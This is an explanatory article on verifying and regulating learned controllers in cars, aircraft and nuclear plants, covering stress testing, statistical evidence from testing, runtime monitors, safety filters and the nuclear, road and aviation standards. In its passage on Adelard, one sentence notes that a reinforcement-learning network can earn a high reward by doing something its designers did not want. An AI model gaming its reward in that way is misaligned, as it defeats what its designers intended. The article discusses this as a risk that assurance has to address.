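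In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose automating part of this work for self-driving cars. They want to move scenarios from what ISO 21448 calls Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous). They suggest varying the parameters of known hazardous scenarios in simulation. A machine-learning model would combine hazardous events with HAZOP keywords and rate the resulting accidents. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows yet how many new scenarios it would find. They also point out that highly automated cars can create hazards that do not appear in records of real driving, which limits what engineers can learn from those records.

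### Adaptive stress testing

A simulator can try many more variations than a team can discuss. But a mature controller seldom fails, so most runs with random variations find no failure. Falsification concentrates the runs where a failure is more likely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any failure, from finding the *most likely* failure and from estimating the total probability of failure.

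Likelihood matters because a search for any crash tends to find useless ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. A simulator can always produce that crash, and no controller could avoid it.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning against the controller. A second learning algorithm, the adversary, controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Its reward favours crashes that result from likely disturbances. One version of the reward works as follows:

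- At each time step, the adversary receives log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of the disturbance a that it chose.
- If the run ends in a crash, the adversary receives nothing more.
- If the run ends without a crash, the adversary receives a large penalty, which increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities ranks sequences of disturbances in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so the first rule favours the most likely sequence. The distance penalty lets the adversary improve before it has caused any crash, because its score rises as it gets closer to one.

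Suppose the braking car's distance sensor has a new, normally distributed error every half second, with a standard deviation of one metre. Apart from a constant, log p(a) is then −a²/2. A single error of ten metres lowers the adversary's score by 50 points, while ten errors of one metre lower it by only 5 in total. The adversary therefore tends to learn long runs of small errors in the same direction. Such errors can cause a collision, as in an earlier section, where a constant error of one metre made a car that started 32 metres from the obstacle at 16 m/s hit it.

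Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance family described in the second section. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator did not expose its internal state, so the search algorithm chose the seeds of its random-number generator, which determine all its "random" events. The researchers gave their findings to the ACAS X developers. They also ran ACAS X in parallel with the older system it was to replace and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. After retraining a network, engineers could use the same comparison to find crashes that the old version avoided.

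Until recently, researchers had demonstrated these methods mostly on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares adaptive stress testing with random simulation and with a *diffusion model*, a type of generative network, trained to produce increasingly dangerous errors.

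| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Cloud computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Both learned methods also needed training runs before this comparison. The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause crashes, so it does not mean that the truck is dangerous. The adversary's sequences of errors were also much less likely than those from the diffusion model. In four of the nine collisions that the diffusion model caused, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

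Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same failure repeatedly, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Once the adversary learns one reliable way to cause a crash, training does little to push it toward others, so a high collision rate can represent very few distinct problems. In this case, the adversary also added errors that played no part in the crash.

Searching over more kinds of variation helps find unlisted failures. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a method that first trains an adversary to drive another car, then varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds of the runs that failed. With the same number of tests, this method found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. Sitorus and colleagues trained an adversary to steer several ships at once towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary remained effective against another version of that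 system, so engineers may not have to restart the search after every update.

All of these searches can find only scenarios that the simulator can represent. The truck study varied position errors within a cut-in that the researchers had chosen, and its adversary could not have found a tyre lying on the road. If the simulator for the braking car contains only d and v, no search will find an approaching obstacle. Adaptive stress testing is good at finding unlisted values and combinations of the simulator's variables, but people still have to think of the variables it lacks.

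A crash in the simulator may also be impossible on the road. Warner and colleagues did not test whether the failures they found occur with a real truck. When a search finds no failures, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor, so Sitorus and colleagues state that falsification gives no formal proof of correctness.

### What failure-free operation can show

Real operation includes variables that nobody modelled, so it can provide evidence about unlisted scenarios. The simplest calculation assumes that a controller completes n trials without a failure, that the trials are independent, and that each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The probability of no failures is then

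(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Such a record therefore supports a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, the 2,000 random truck simulations without a collision support a collision rate below 3/2,000, or 0.15% per cut-in, as long as real sensor errors follow the assumed distribution. The collisions that the adversary found are consistent with this bound, because a rate below 0.15% need not be zero.

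Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, a research institute. Brian Smith of NASA quoted their main result on a mailing list for safety engineers (Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

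Testing for less serious outcomes takes far fewer miles because they are more frequent. RAND gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. That was still more than any developer had logged in 2016, when the most was about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

Fleets are now much larger. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had added 50 million of those miles in three months, so at the same pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

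But those miles included some serious crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. With three failures instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes 7.75, which gives an upper limit of about 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles. The comparable rate for human drivers is about 21. Waymo's own data therefore give strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

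The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. A single fatality would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. According to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo's data also come from city streets, while the 1.09 figure is an average over all American roads.

Waymo calculates the human figures itself, from police reports with a correction for minor injury crashes that drivers never report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but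 only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small.

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one trial to the next, but the rate changes when a fleet enters a new city or a company updates its software. Miles driven by an older version are evidence about the new one only if the update did not make the software less safe. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand trips on one foggy evening share the same fog, so they provide less evidence than a thousand trips on different days.

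An average can also hide a dangerous scenario. If a car fails at every roadworks of a particular kind, but meets one only once in 100 million miles, its overall record will still look excellent. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents.

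### Very low failure rates

For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating this level of reliability by testing would take three billion failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years.

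Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the probability that software survives another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million.

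An observer could be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and that belief also needs evidence. A mathematical proof gives limited support because, as Littlewood and Strigini also note, it covers a formal description of the product, not the product itself. A good record with similar products also gives limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success next time is 11/12, or about 92%.

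Fixing every failure as it appears still leaves rare faults in place, because the frequent ones show up first. The 1993 paper cites data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Rare driving scenarios may be similar. If so, each further improvement in safety would take longer to achieve and to confirm.

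Faster computers can now simulate far more of a system's operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini review their earlier argument and accept that this helps, but say that the trustworthiness of the test equipment then limits confidence. A trillion simulated miles would remove almost all the statistical uncertainty but would not test the controller on a pedestrian the simulator omits. They also say that the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence, although they are commonly read as having set a fixed numerical limit.

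### Estimating how much remains unseen

*Good-Turing estimation* addresses how complete a list of scenarios is, which failure rates do not show. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the idea during their wartime codebreaking work, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with other road users and engineers sort them into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right" or "lorry reverses out of a driveway". If 60 types occur exactly once, the estimated probability that the next encounter is of a new type is

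60/10,000 = 0.6%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 10,000 encounters at random and treat it as the next one. Its type is new to the remaining 9,999 only if it was the sole example. This is true of 60 encounters, so the chance of picking one is 60 in 10,000. The number of types that occurred hundreds of times does not affect the estimate.

At 0.6%, the fleet would meet a new type about once in every 167 encounters, so the list is far from complete. If the proportion falls as the fleet drives further, engineers have evidence that the list is becoming more complete.

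Like the 3/n rule, the estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions do not change. If it snowed in a city for the first time, the old figure would no longer apply. The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type of encounter. If "pedestrian crosses the road" is a single type, the list soon looks complete, but if clothing, speed and direction all count, almost every encounter is new. The vehicle must also record encounters correctly. If it logs a woman pushing a bicycle as an "unknown object", a new type may be counted as an old one.

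A new type of encounter is not necessarily dangerous, so 0.6% is not an accident rate. The method also cannot support claims about very rare events, because with 10,000 encounters the smallest estimate above zero is one in 10,000. An estimate of zero means only that every type in the sample has occurred at least twice.

### Probabilities for the faults in the model

Some verifiers calculate a probability of failure, which can be mistaken for an estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, MOSAIC (unrelated to the Mosaic method for aircraft and car controllers in an earlier section). It applies to controllers whose commands sometimes go wrong. In the experiments, every command had a 20% chance of taking effect twice.

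MOSAIC divides the starting states into boxes and uses branch-and-bound to determine which command the network gives in each part of a box. It then follows every possible outcome, with its probability, for a fixed number of steps. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from each box. The bound is sound because MOSAIC over-approximates the possible states at each step and uses the worst case when states in the same box behave differently.

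Suppose the controlled system can survive one doubled command from a given starting state, but not two. The probability of at least two doubled commands in seven steps is about 42%, so the failure probability is at most 42%. Bacci and Parker calculated seven-step bounds for a pendulum in about 50 minutes and for a pole balanced on a cart in about 30 minutes.

This calculation takes the 20% as an input and assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly. For the braking car, such an analysis could include a 1% chance that a brake command fails, but it would assign zero probability to an approaching obstacle, because the model contains no such event. A probabilistic proof, like a deterministic one, is therefore limited to the faults or scenarios that have been listed.

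### Taking over from the network

No search or estimate removes the risk completely, so engineers also protect the machine while it is running. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the learned controller runs alongside a much simpler one that engineers can verify. A monitor normally lets the learned controller operate the machine, but switches to the simpler one when waiting any longer could make recovery impossible.

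For the braking car, the simple controller can be full braking at 8 m/s², which stops the car in v²/16 metres. Suppose the monitor checks the car every half second. In the worst case, the network does not brake at all before the next check and the car travels another 0.5v metres. The monitor should therefore let the network continue only if

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/16.

Otherwise it brakes fully until the car stops. This prevents the crashes from the first and third sections. A car that starts 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s would need 35 metres to pass the check, so the monitor brakes at once and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. A car that starts 40 metres away at 24 m/s stops 4 metres short. A car that starts 32 metres away at 16 m/s always passes the check, so the network drives without interference.

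The proof of this arrangement does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds even if the network is badly trained, has changed through retraining, or never brakes. Engineers can therefore use this arrangement with a network that is much too large to verify.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement around human pilots since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Like a large network, a pilot is a controller that nobody can verify. The system protects only against collisions with the terrain in its map, not with other aircraft.

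### Shields and safety filters

*Shielding* checks each command before it takes effect and replaces only the unsafe ones. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The shield lets the learned controller accelerate only if the train could accelerate until the next check and still brake in time. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and is checked every second. It would cover about 20 metres before the next check and need another 210 to stop, so the shield blocks acceleration when fewer than about 230 metres remain.

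Engineers can build a shield from a verified control envelope. For example, a shield based on the highway rules that Prebet and colleagues proved safe could override their second network wherever it broke those rules.

Shields tend to be cautious because their models have to cover the worst case. Feng and colleagues let a train's shield update its limits as the train collects measurements. Suppose the commanded braking is 1 m/s² but engineers can initially guarantee only 0.7 m/s². The shield has to allow 286 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later support 0.93 m/s², it needs to allow only 215 metres. The safety guarantee becomes probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. The basic version also assumes that the relation between commanded and actual acceleration stays the same, so an icy section of track would make the earlier measurements misleading.

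A *safety filter* based on a barrier certificate changes the command as little as possible. It uses the condition h′ ≥ −λh from the section on proofs for all time. For the braking car, h = 0.5d − v, and with λ = 1 the condition becomes

a ≥ 1.5v − 0.5d.

The filter passes the network's command if it satisfies this inequality and otherwise raises it to the smallest value that does. The original network always satisfies the inequality inside the invariant set, but the retrained network from an earlier section, with a weight of 0.3 on distance, does not always do so. At 32 metres and 16 m/s, the retrained network commands 6.4 m/s², which the filter raises to 8. This prevents the crash that retraining had caused, without anyone having to verify the new weights.

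Barrier functions are hard to design for robots in complicated surroundings, as Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) note in *Failing with Grace*. Engineers therefore often use simple ones that rule out many safe movements. The filter and the controller can also conflict and leave the robot stuck, for instance when the controller keeps steering towards a goal behind an obstacle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find a larger set of safe states, but it needs more computation.

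### When the fallback is wrong too

The monitor for the braking car was designed for a stationary obstacle. Suppose again that the obstacle is a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s, and that the car starts 32 metres away at 16 m/s. The car passes the monitor's first four checks. It fails the next one, two seconds after the start, and the monitor brakes fully, but the car and the cyclist collide about 0.3 seconds later.

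The car is then moving at about 1.8 m/s, compared with 3.4 m/s without the monitor. The monitor makes the crash less severe but does not prevent it. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car with 6 metres to spare, but the rule for using this fallback came from the wrong model. Simplex, shields and safety filters share this weakness. They protect well against unexpected behaviour by the network because their proofs hold whatever the network does, but those proofs still depend on assumptions about how the environment behaves.

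Engineers can reduce this weakness by also monitoring the assumptions. The model assumes that the obstacle is stationary and predicts that the car will be 24.9 metres from it after half a second. Because the cyclist is approaching, the actual distance is only 22.4 metres. If the sensor is accurate to within a metre, the 2.5-metre difference shows that an assumption is wrong. Full braking at that moment would stop the car about 5 metres from the cyclist.

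This monitor does not need a list of causes. It would respond the same way to a rolling barrel or a car reversing out of a parking space, because each makes the distance shrink too quickly. But the cause has to affect a quantity that the monitor measures, early enough for the fallback to work. A child standing behind a parked van causes no discrepancy until she steps out. The fallback also has to suit the situation, and full braking could be wrong if a lorry is close behind.

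Other monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. They may compare a camera image with training images, or measure how much several separately trained networks disagree about it. Such a monitor could detect a sandstorm if the training data contained only clear weather. It would not detect the approaching cyclist from a single reading, because a reading of 32 metres and 16 m/s is ordinary.

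It is also hard to measure how often these detectors miss unfamiliar inputs, because testers have to supply the inputs and the result applies only to similar ones. If a detector catches all 300 unfamiliar images in a test, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below 1% for images like those, but not for kinds of image that nobody thought to include.

Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. At ten images per second, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary image in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard each time would be dangerous, and engineers would be under pressure to make the detector less sensitive or delay its response. Uber's designers added their one-second pause before emergency braking because of false alarms.

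The protection works best when it does not share the network's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are difficult for every version. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the network is even less independent of it. If the camera software does not recognise a pedestrian, the network and the monitor both act as if the road were clear.

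## What do regulators and standards require for known and unknown scenarios?

Regulators in nuclear power, road transport and aviation all expect engineers to analyse the hazards they can list. None of them requires a mathematical proof about a learned controller, and such a proof could be only part of a safety argument. The sectors differ more in how they deal with unlisted hazards. Nuclear regulators rely mainly on protective equipment that works whatever the network does. Carmakers search for new scenarios and drive long distances. Aircraft manufacturers follow a controlled development process and keep the system within defined conditions.

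The documents also differ in legal force. Laws and regulations are binding. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and guidance describes one way to comply that a regulator is likely to accept. Research commissioned by a regulator does not bind the regulator or anyone else. Most of what regulators have published about AI is guidance or research.

| | Nuclear power | Road transport | Aviation |
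|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | Analysis of assumed events against acceptance criteria | Tests and analysis of known scenarios, then a judgement of the remaining risk | Safety assessment, stricter for more severe failures |
| Unlisted hazards | Independent layers of protection | Searches, random tests, road driving, monitoring after release | Defined operating conditions, evidence about new data, monitoring |
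| Formal proof about the network | Not required | Not required, usable as evidence | Not required, recognised as possible evidence |
| Learned controllers in safety functions | Very hard to justify if failure would be severe | Possible if the manufacturer can justify the risk | Guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning |
| Main documents on AI | Principles and research | Voluntary specification | Guidance and a proposal |

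### What nuclear law already requires

In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that British nuclear law mostly tells a site operator what to achieve, not how to achieve it. The operator has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which includes comparing the chosen design with the alternatives. No British rule bans neural networks from nuclear sites, but none specifies what evidence would be enough to justify using one.

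American law is more specific. The General Design Criteria, part of the federal regulations for reactors, require a protection system separate enough from the control systems to survive their failures. This system must also keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the nuclear reaction, such as accidental control rod withdrawal. These rules are decades old and do not mention neural networks, but they apply whatever kind of controller moves the rods.

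The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned Southwest Research Institute to look for where its existing rules and guides would not fit AI. The 2024 report identified, among other gaps, guides that assume a person will carry out an action. Such a gap leaves an applicant without an agreed way to show compliance, although it does not prohibit AI.

ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission set out their shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither requirements nor guidance, and that approval by one regulator would not bind the others. It is still the clearest joint account of what they would ask about a learned controller.

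The three regulators sort uses of AI by the consequences of failure and by how independently the AI acts.

| | People make the decisions, with help from AI | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3, such as AI that helps engineers design safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

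In Region 3, a person can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In Region 4, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to handle its failures. The braking network would belong in Region 4 because a person would have only a few seconds to notice a bad command and press the brake.

An AI system in Region 1 can still affect safety. The regulators give the example of a system that analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. If the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. The AI does not operate the reactor controls in this example, so an analysis limited to those controls would not cover this risk.

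### How defence in depth limits the claim for a network

*Defence in depth*, a long-established principle in nuclear engineering, means protecting a plant with several independent layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The three regulators expect the principle to still apply to AI, so that safety never depends entirely on the AI or any other single element.

Suppose a learned controller moves a reactor's control rods when electricity demand changes. A separate protection system, with its own sensors and conventional electronics, shuts the reactor down if power or temperature exceeds a fixed limit. Assume that the controller makes a dangerous error in at most one power change in 100, and that the protection system fails at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in at most one power change in a million.

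These illustrative figures show why regulators care so much about architecture. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing that the whole arrangement fails at most once in a million power changes would take three million power changes without a failure. Testing the layers separately would take only 300 power changes and 30,000 demands on the protection system, but this is enough only if the layers fail independently. If one network error in a thousand comes from a sensor fault that also disables the protection system, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in a million.

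The regulators consider that no method currently exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. If an operator cannot support a claim of one error in 100, the cautious assumption is that the network errs every time. The operator can then claim only the protection system's failure probability of one in 10,000. To get back to one in a million, the operator would need a better protection system or another independent layer that fails no more than once in 100 demands.

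Defence in depth also lets the safety argument cover some scenarios whose causes are unknown. Analysts already assume a mistaken rod withdrawal as an initiating event and calculate whether the protection system copes with it. They therefore do not need to list every combination of measurements that might make the network withdraw a rod by mistake, which nobody could do, as long as the effect on the plant is one they have analysed.

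This works only if the network cannot cause anything worse than the event analysed. For example, the motor might limit how fast a rod can move, whatever the network commands. But if the same network controls the rods, the boron concentration and the feedwater pumps, it could make errors in all three at once, and analysing each malfunction separately would not cover that combination.

### Limiting the network's output

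For some uses, engineers can make every possible output of the network safe. The three regulators suggest using conventional equipment to limit an AI system's inputs and outputs, so that trust depends on the wider system. A mechanical stop on a valve or a simple program that caps a number would do this.

In the braking-car example, suppose the original formula is a conventional controller, and a large learned component may add between 0 and 1 m/s² of braking to make the ride smoother. On the boundary of the invariant set, the conventional controller brakes at 0.5v, which is just enough to keep the car in the set. Extra braking also keeps it there, so the proof holds for every value the learned component can produce, without anyone analysing its weights.

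If the component may also reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s², the proof fails. A car that starts 32 metres from the obstacle at 16 m/s could then hit it after 4.9 seconds, at about 1.8 m/s. A limit on the output is useful only if engineers have shown that every output within the limit is safe.

The safety consultancy Adelard discusses this approach in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for ONR. Adelard adds that bounded outputs are not enough to justify using AI, because a random number generator could satisfy the same bounds. The operator also has to show that the AI is useful enough to be preferable to conventional equipment.

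### What ONR's researchers think can be justified

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software. British assessors normally expect two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. *Production excellence* shows that the developers followed good practice from specification to commissioning. *Independent confidence-building measures* test whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

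Neural networks cause problems for both. Developers of conventional software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and correct the code if it is wrong. Training data determine what a network does, so there is usually no particular line to inspect or correct. Retraining to remove one error can introduce others. Independent testing of the finished network still leaves the gaps between tested points described in the first section.

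Adelard considers that independent checks of the trained model itself often amount to black-box testing. It also argues that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program instead. This second argument is convincing for a network that recognises objects in images, but less so for the small controllers in earlier sections, because a safety proof needs only a condition that the output must satisfy. For the half-second model of the braking car, the condition 2.5v − d ≤ a ≤ 2v allows a range of commands, and choosing well within that range can still be difficult enough to justify training a network.

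Adelard recommends monitors that keep an AI system's behaviour within limits known to be safe. If engineers can write such a limit for a monitor, they can also try to prove before deployment that a small network respects it. The proof would be a confidence-building measure for the network, and the monitor would remain as a separate layer. Adelard judges the difficulties insurmountable for all but "the simplest applications", so its conclusion does not rule out this approach.

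An operator can justify a wider system that contains AI in three ways, according to Adelard:

- The system can tolerate the AI's failures, for example because its outputs cannot cause harm.
- Other equipment or people detect the failures and prevent harm.
- The AI can cause harm, but it removes larger risks and no reasonable alternative does better.

The last of these might apply to a robot that keeps workers away from radiation. The three regulators give a similar example, hazardous work in a glove box, which is a sealed cabinet that operators reach into through built-in gloves. A machine might damage the cabinet, but this risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

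How much an AI system controls affects whether engineers can list the ways it can go wrong. Adelard distinguishes systems that provide information, give advice, exercise limited control or act with full autonomy. If a system has limited control, for example over a single actuator, engineers may be able to list the ways its output can be wrong, such as too high or too low, even though they cannot predict when it will be wrong. A fully autonomous system can plan long sequences of actions, and nobody is likely to be able to list them all. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy only where every possible behaviour is safe, such as for a robot in an enclosed space where it cannot cause a hazard.

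Controllers that keep learning after deployment are even harder to justify, since the operator would have to tolerate any behaviour they might learn. Adelard mostly assumes that training ends before deployment. For reinforcement learning, it adds that the developer has to justify the reward function, because a network can earn a high reward by doing something the designers did not want.

A human supervisor does not necessarily solve these problems. Adelard warns that the supervisor has to recognise a failure and act in time, and that organisations sometimes include a person mainly to take the blame. The Uber crash in an earlier section shows how supervision can fail, although the operator there was also distracted. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on automated monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, and against using a network's own "confidence" score in a reliability calculation.

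### Which nuclear uses has ONR tried out?

From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR and its partners tested ONR's approach on practical cases in a *regulatory sandbox*, a project in which operators and regulators discuss a proposed technology before anyone applies for permission. They considered networks that analyse images, all trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. None of the networks controlled a reactor or used reinforcement learning.

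In one case, a neural network would inspect X-ray images of welds and a second network would decide which defects needed action. A human inspector would review every image with such a defect, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target was the current industry standard of a 90% probability of detecting the defects that matter, at 95% confidence.

This is a statistical target that requires a modest number of tests. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the probability of finding 29 defects out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, provided the test defects represent those in real welds. If the network misses one, the same claim requires 46 defects. Even this many can be hard to obtain, because good manufacturing leaves few real defects.

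In another case, a network would pick out particular items of nuclear waste. The existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place, and the operators want to keep it that way. The network detects only about 80% of the items, so it could not support that safety claim by itself. The proposal is credible because here too there is an independent layer, a separate radiation detector that does not use AI and checks what the network selects.

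ONR found no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, although this was not a formal regulatory position. It also reported early signs that suitable architectures might make some systems with AI safe enough to approve. But it still summarises the research as showing that nobody has found a suitable way to assure the AI when failure could have severe consequences. The sandbox results are therefore encouraging for image analysis with independent checks, but they provide little evidence about a learned reactor controller.

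### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448 deals with known and unknown driving scenarios in separate clauses. Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Under it, engineers evaluate the sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, and then the complete system. They also judge whether the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

A proof about the braking network would be useful evidence, but it would cover only planning in one scenario, whereas Clause 10 concerns the whole vehicle in all known scenarios. The engineers would still have to show that the camera or radar detects the obstacle, that the brakes respond as assumed and that the parts work together.

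Clause 10 is also more lenient than a deterministic specification, which is false if even one collision occurs within the described set. ISO 21448 may allow the manufacturer to accept such a failure if it is rare enough or its consequences are mild enough.

Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Engineers cannot test these directly, so they use methods that may encounter them by chance or by search, such as randomised simulations and long drives on public roads. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and uses it to calculate how much testing to do. For example, if the criterion is no more than one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres, the 3/n rule gives a target of 30 million kilometres without such an event.

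The evidence from Clause 11 is therefore statistical and has the limits described in the previous section. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the test routes included enough fog, roadworks and oncoming cyclists. ISO 21448 also provides for monitoring after the cars go on sale. If a customer's car encounters a new hazard, the scenario becomes known and engineers can analyse it under Clause 10.

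ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard, but binding rules use similar ideas. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's involvement, prohibits them from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Countries that apply the regulation check this before approving a vehicle. The United States has no equivalent approval before sale, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. As in the nuclear guidance on lists of events, the word "foreseeable" does not specify which events belong on the list.

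ISO 21448 was not written specifically for machine learning, so ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, and they manage the training and test data as carefully as other parts of the design. They then combine evidence from analysis, testing and operation into a structured safety argument. If the data contain no pedestrians outside crosswalks, for example, the developers should find and correct that deficiency.

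ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It gives developers a better process for finding gaps in their data, but developers who follow it carefully can still miss a scenario that nobody thought of. It does not ban learned controllers from safety functions or require a formal proof.

### Why aviation guidance does not yet cover these controllers

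Rules for large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and forbid any single failure from causing one. "Extremely improbable" usually means less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that nobody could demonstrate this rate by testing alone.

Aviation regulators normally assign conventional software a level based on the consequences of an error, rather than a failure probability. The highest level requires the most thorough development and checking. The main software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets a proof replace some of the tests, at least for conventional programs with written requirements.

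Neural networks do not fit this process well, largely for the reasons Adelard gives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed a process called *learning assurance*. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the training data cover them. Developers also have to provide evidence that the network performs well on new data and that small changes in its inputs do not cause large changes in its output.

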